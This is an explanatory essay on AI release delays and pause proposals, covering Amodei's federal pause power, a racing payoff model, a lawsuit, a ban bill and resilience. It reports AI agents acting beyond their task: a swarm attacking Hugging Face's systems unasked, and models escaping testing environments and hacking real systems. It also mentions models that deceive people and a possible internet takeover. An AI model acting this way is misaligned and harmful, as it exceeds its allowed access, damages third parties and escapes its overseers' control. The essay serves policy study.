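A developer that delays a release may avoid an expensive accident. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A company with customers such as banks and hospitals would pay a good deal to avoid sending such notices. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

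Waiting can also earn the trust of customers and recruits. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei defended the strategy in October by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including holding back Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

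A company that already follows a practice is also well placed to ask for a law requiring it, because it can show that the practice is workable and complying will cost it less than it costs competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues, less generously, that Anthropic has built a reputation for safety partly to strengthen its market position. Both accounts can be true, and a delay that helps the company commercially may still make its models safer.

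In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that leading by example is worth the drawbacks. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for racing to the front, especially since he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

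### How competition weakens the choice to wait

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Mowshowitz reads the policy as committing the company to hold back only when it is in the lead.

Competing companies may all go ahead without waiting even though they would all be better off if they all waited. Suppose companies A and B can each spend six weeks on safety before training a new model. Each will earn $10 billion if they launch together, but a company that waits alone loses $3 billion of sales to the other. If neither waits, accidents at either company will cost each of them an average of $4 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules. Each company that waits reduces this cost by $2 billion for itself and $2 billion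 for the other.

| | B waits | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $5 billion, B earns $11 billion |
| A carries on | A earns $11 billion, B earns $5 billion | A earns $6 billion, B earns $6 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by carrying on. The same is true for B, so both carry on and earn $6 billion each instead of $10 billion.

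Trust can change the result. If waiting while B carries on also brings A $2 billion from loyal customers and better recruits, A earns $7 billion, more than the $6 billion it would earn by carrying on. But A loses more sales by waiting if B's model is nearly as good as its own. If A lost $5 billion in sales instead of $3 billion, it would earn only $5 billion even with the extra trust, so it would carry on. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead.

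A rule that made both companies wait would remove the penalty for waiting alone. Companies may not be able to agree on one privately, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A US rule would still not cover Chinese developers, and according to the Fudan analysis, a lasting pause would need both countries to take part.

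### Models that only their developers can use

When a company delays releasing a model, only its own staff can use the model to write software, run experiments and build its successor. Delaying training keeps the model from everyone, including its developer.

Companies have often done this. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy Fable 5. By late October 2026, OpenAI was again using its most advanced models internally.

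The longer the wait before release, the further outsiders fall behind:

number of models behind = release delay / time between new models

If a developer finishes a new model every six months and waits three months to release each one, outsiders are one model behind half the time. If internal use of its models helps the developer finish one every three months, outsiders are always one model behind, and at one every six weeks they are two behind. A fixed review period therefore leaves outsiders further behind as development speeds up. During the wait, independent researchers cannot study the newest model, and defenders cannot test it on their own systems to prepare for its abilities.

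Delaying release also does not protect the public from a model that escapes the company's control. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. Limits on training or internal use could prevent such accidents.

Anthropic has begun to place modest limits on internal use. For the first 14 days, it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. A 14-day rule would have covered the first two of those weeks, and a 90-day rule would have covered nearly 13.

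### Amodei's proposal for a federal power to pause

Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether neither possible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would take the lead. He wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Under new legislation, a federal body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, could decide when a pause was necessary.

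He also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but he prefers blocking particular models because a developer can then end the pause by making its model safer. The blocked developer bears the cost of the delay, while a competitor with better safeguards can keep selling. In the two-company example, this would give the company with better safeguards a commercial advantage.

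Unlike the existing voluntary review, Amodei's proposed law would cover models that a company never releases. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using one internally, and a federal agency or licensed auditor would check their assessments. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

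A pause is easiest to enforce on pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can track the huge resources this stage requires and roughly predict what the resulting model will be able to do. It also warns that progress was starting to come from outside pre-training. A law that covered only pre-training would not have applied to the September escape, which led OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning.

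The greatest difficulty is defining the threshold for a pause. If the law does not say what counts as adequate safety, officials could use the power as they used export controls against Fable 5, without notice or an end date. If the definition is too precise, developers may train their models to pass the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies also had to use the extra time to build serious controls.

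Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He estimates that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is a small part of that time, so most of the benefit he hopes for depends on other companies slowing down too.

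### Proposals for a ban or a court order

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

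The bill would stop all American developers at once, so none would lose customers to another by waiting. But safer developers would have to stop along with careless ones, and better safeguards would not exempt a system from the ban on superintelligence, which only Congress could lift. Developers would lose sales of future models while still owing for computing, and over a long pause the cloud providers might receive less money than they expected.

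On November 12, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

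This approach does not require a new law, but a judge would have to decide which models were too advanced and what would make it safe to continue. An order would bind only the five companies in the case, so Amazon or a Chinese developer could carry on. The suit also gives executives a reason to say less about danger, because a company that explains a voluntary delay as candidly as Amodei did may be giving its opponents evidence.

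### The case for resilience instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan prefer to strengthen society's ability to cope with AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

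| Proposal | Who decides | What ends the pause | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal power | A federal body, under a new law | Safeguards that match the model's ability | The developer of the blocked model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, which would also create a new department | For superintelligence, a change in the law | All advanced developers in the US |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A court | A later ruling or a settlement | The five companies |
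| Kapoor and colleagues | Governments and other institutions | There is no pause | Those that fund the reforms |

Resilience protects against any model, including a stolen or foreign one, and does not require officials to predict which model will be dangerous. However, institutions change slowly, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. Better institutions would also do little to stop a company from training a model it could not control.

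The two approaches can work together, because a delay gives institutions time to prepare and resilience determines how much they accomplish in that time. So far, the spending has heavily favoured delay. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source organisations, about half of one per cent of the sales it might lose from its six-week delay.
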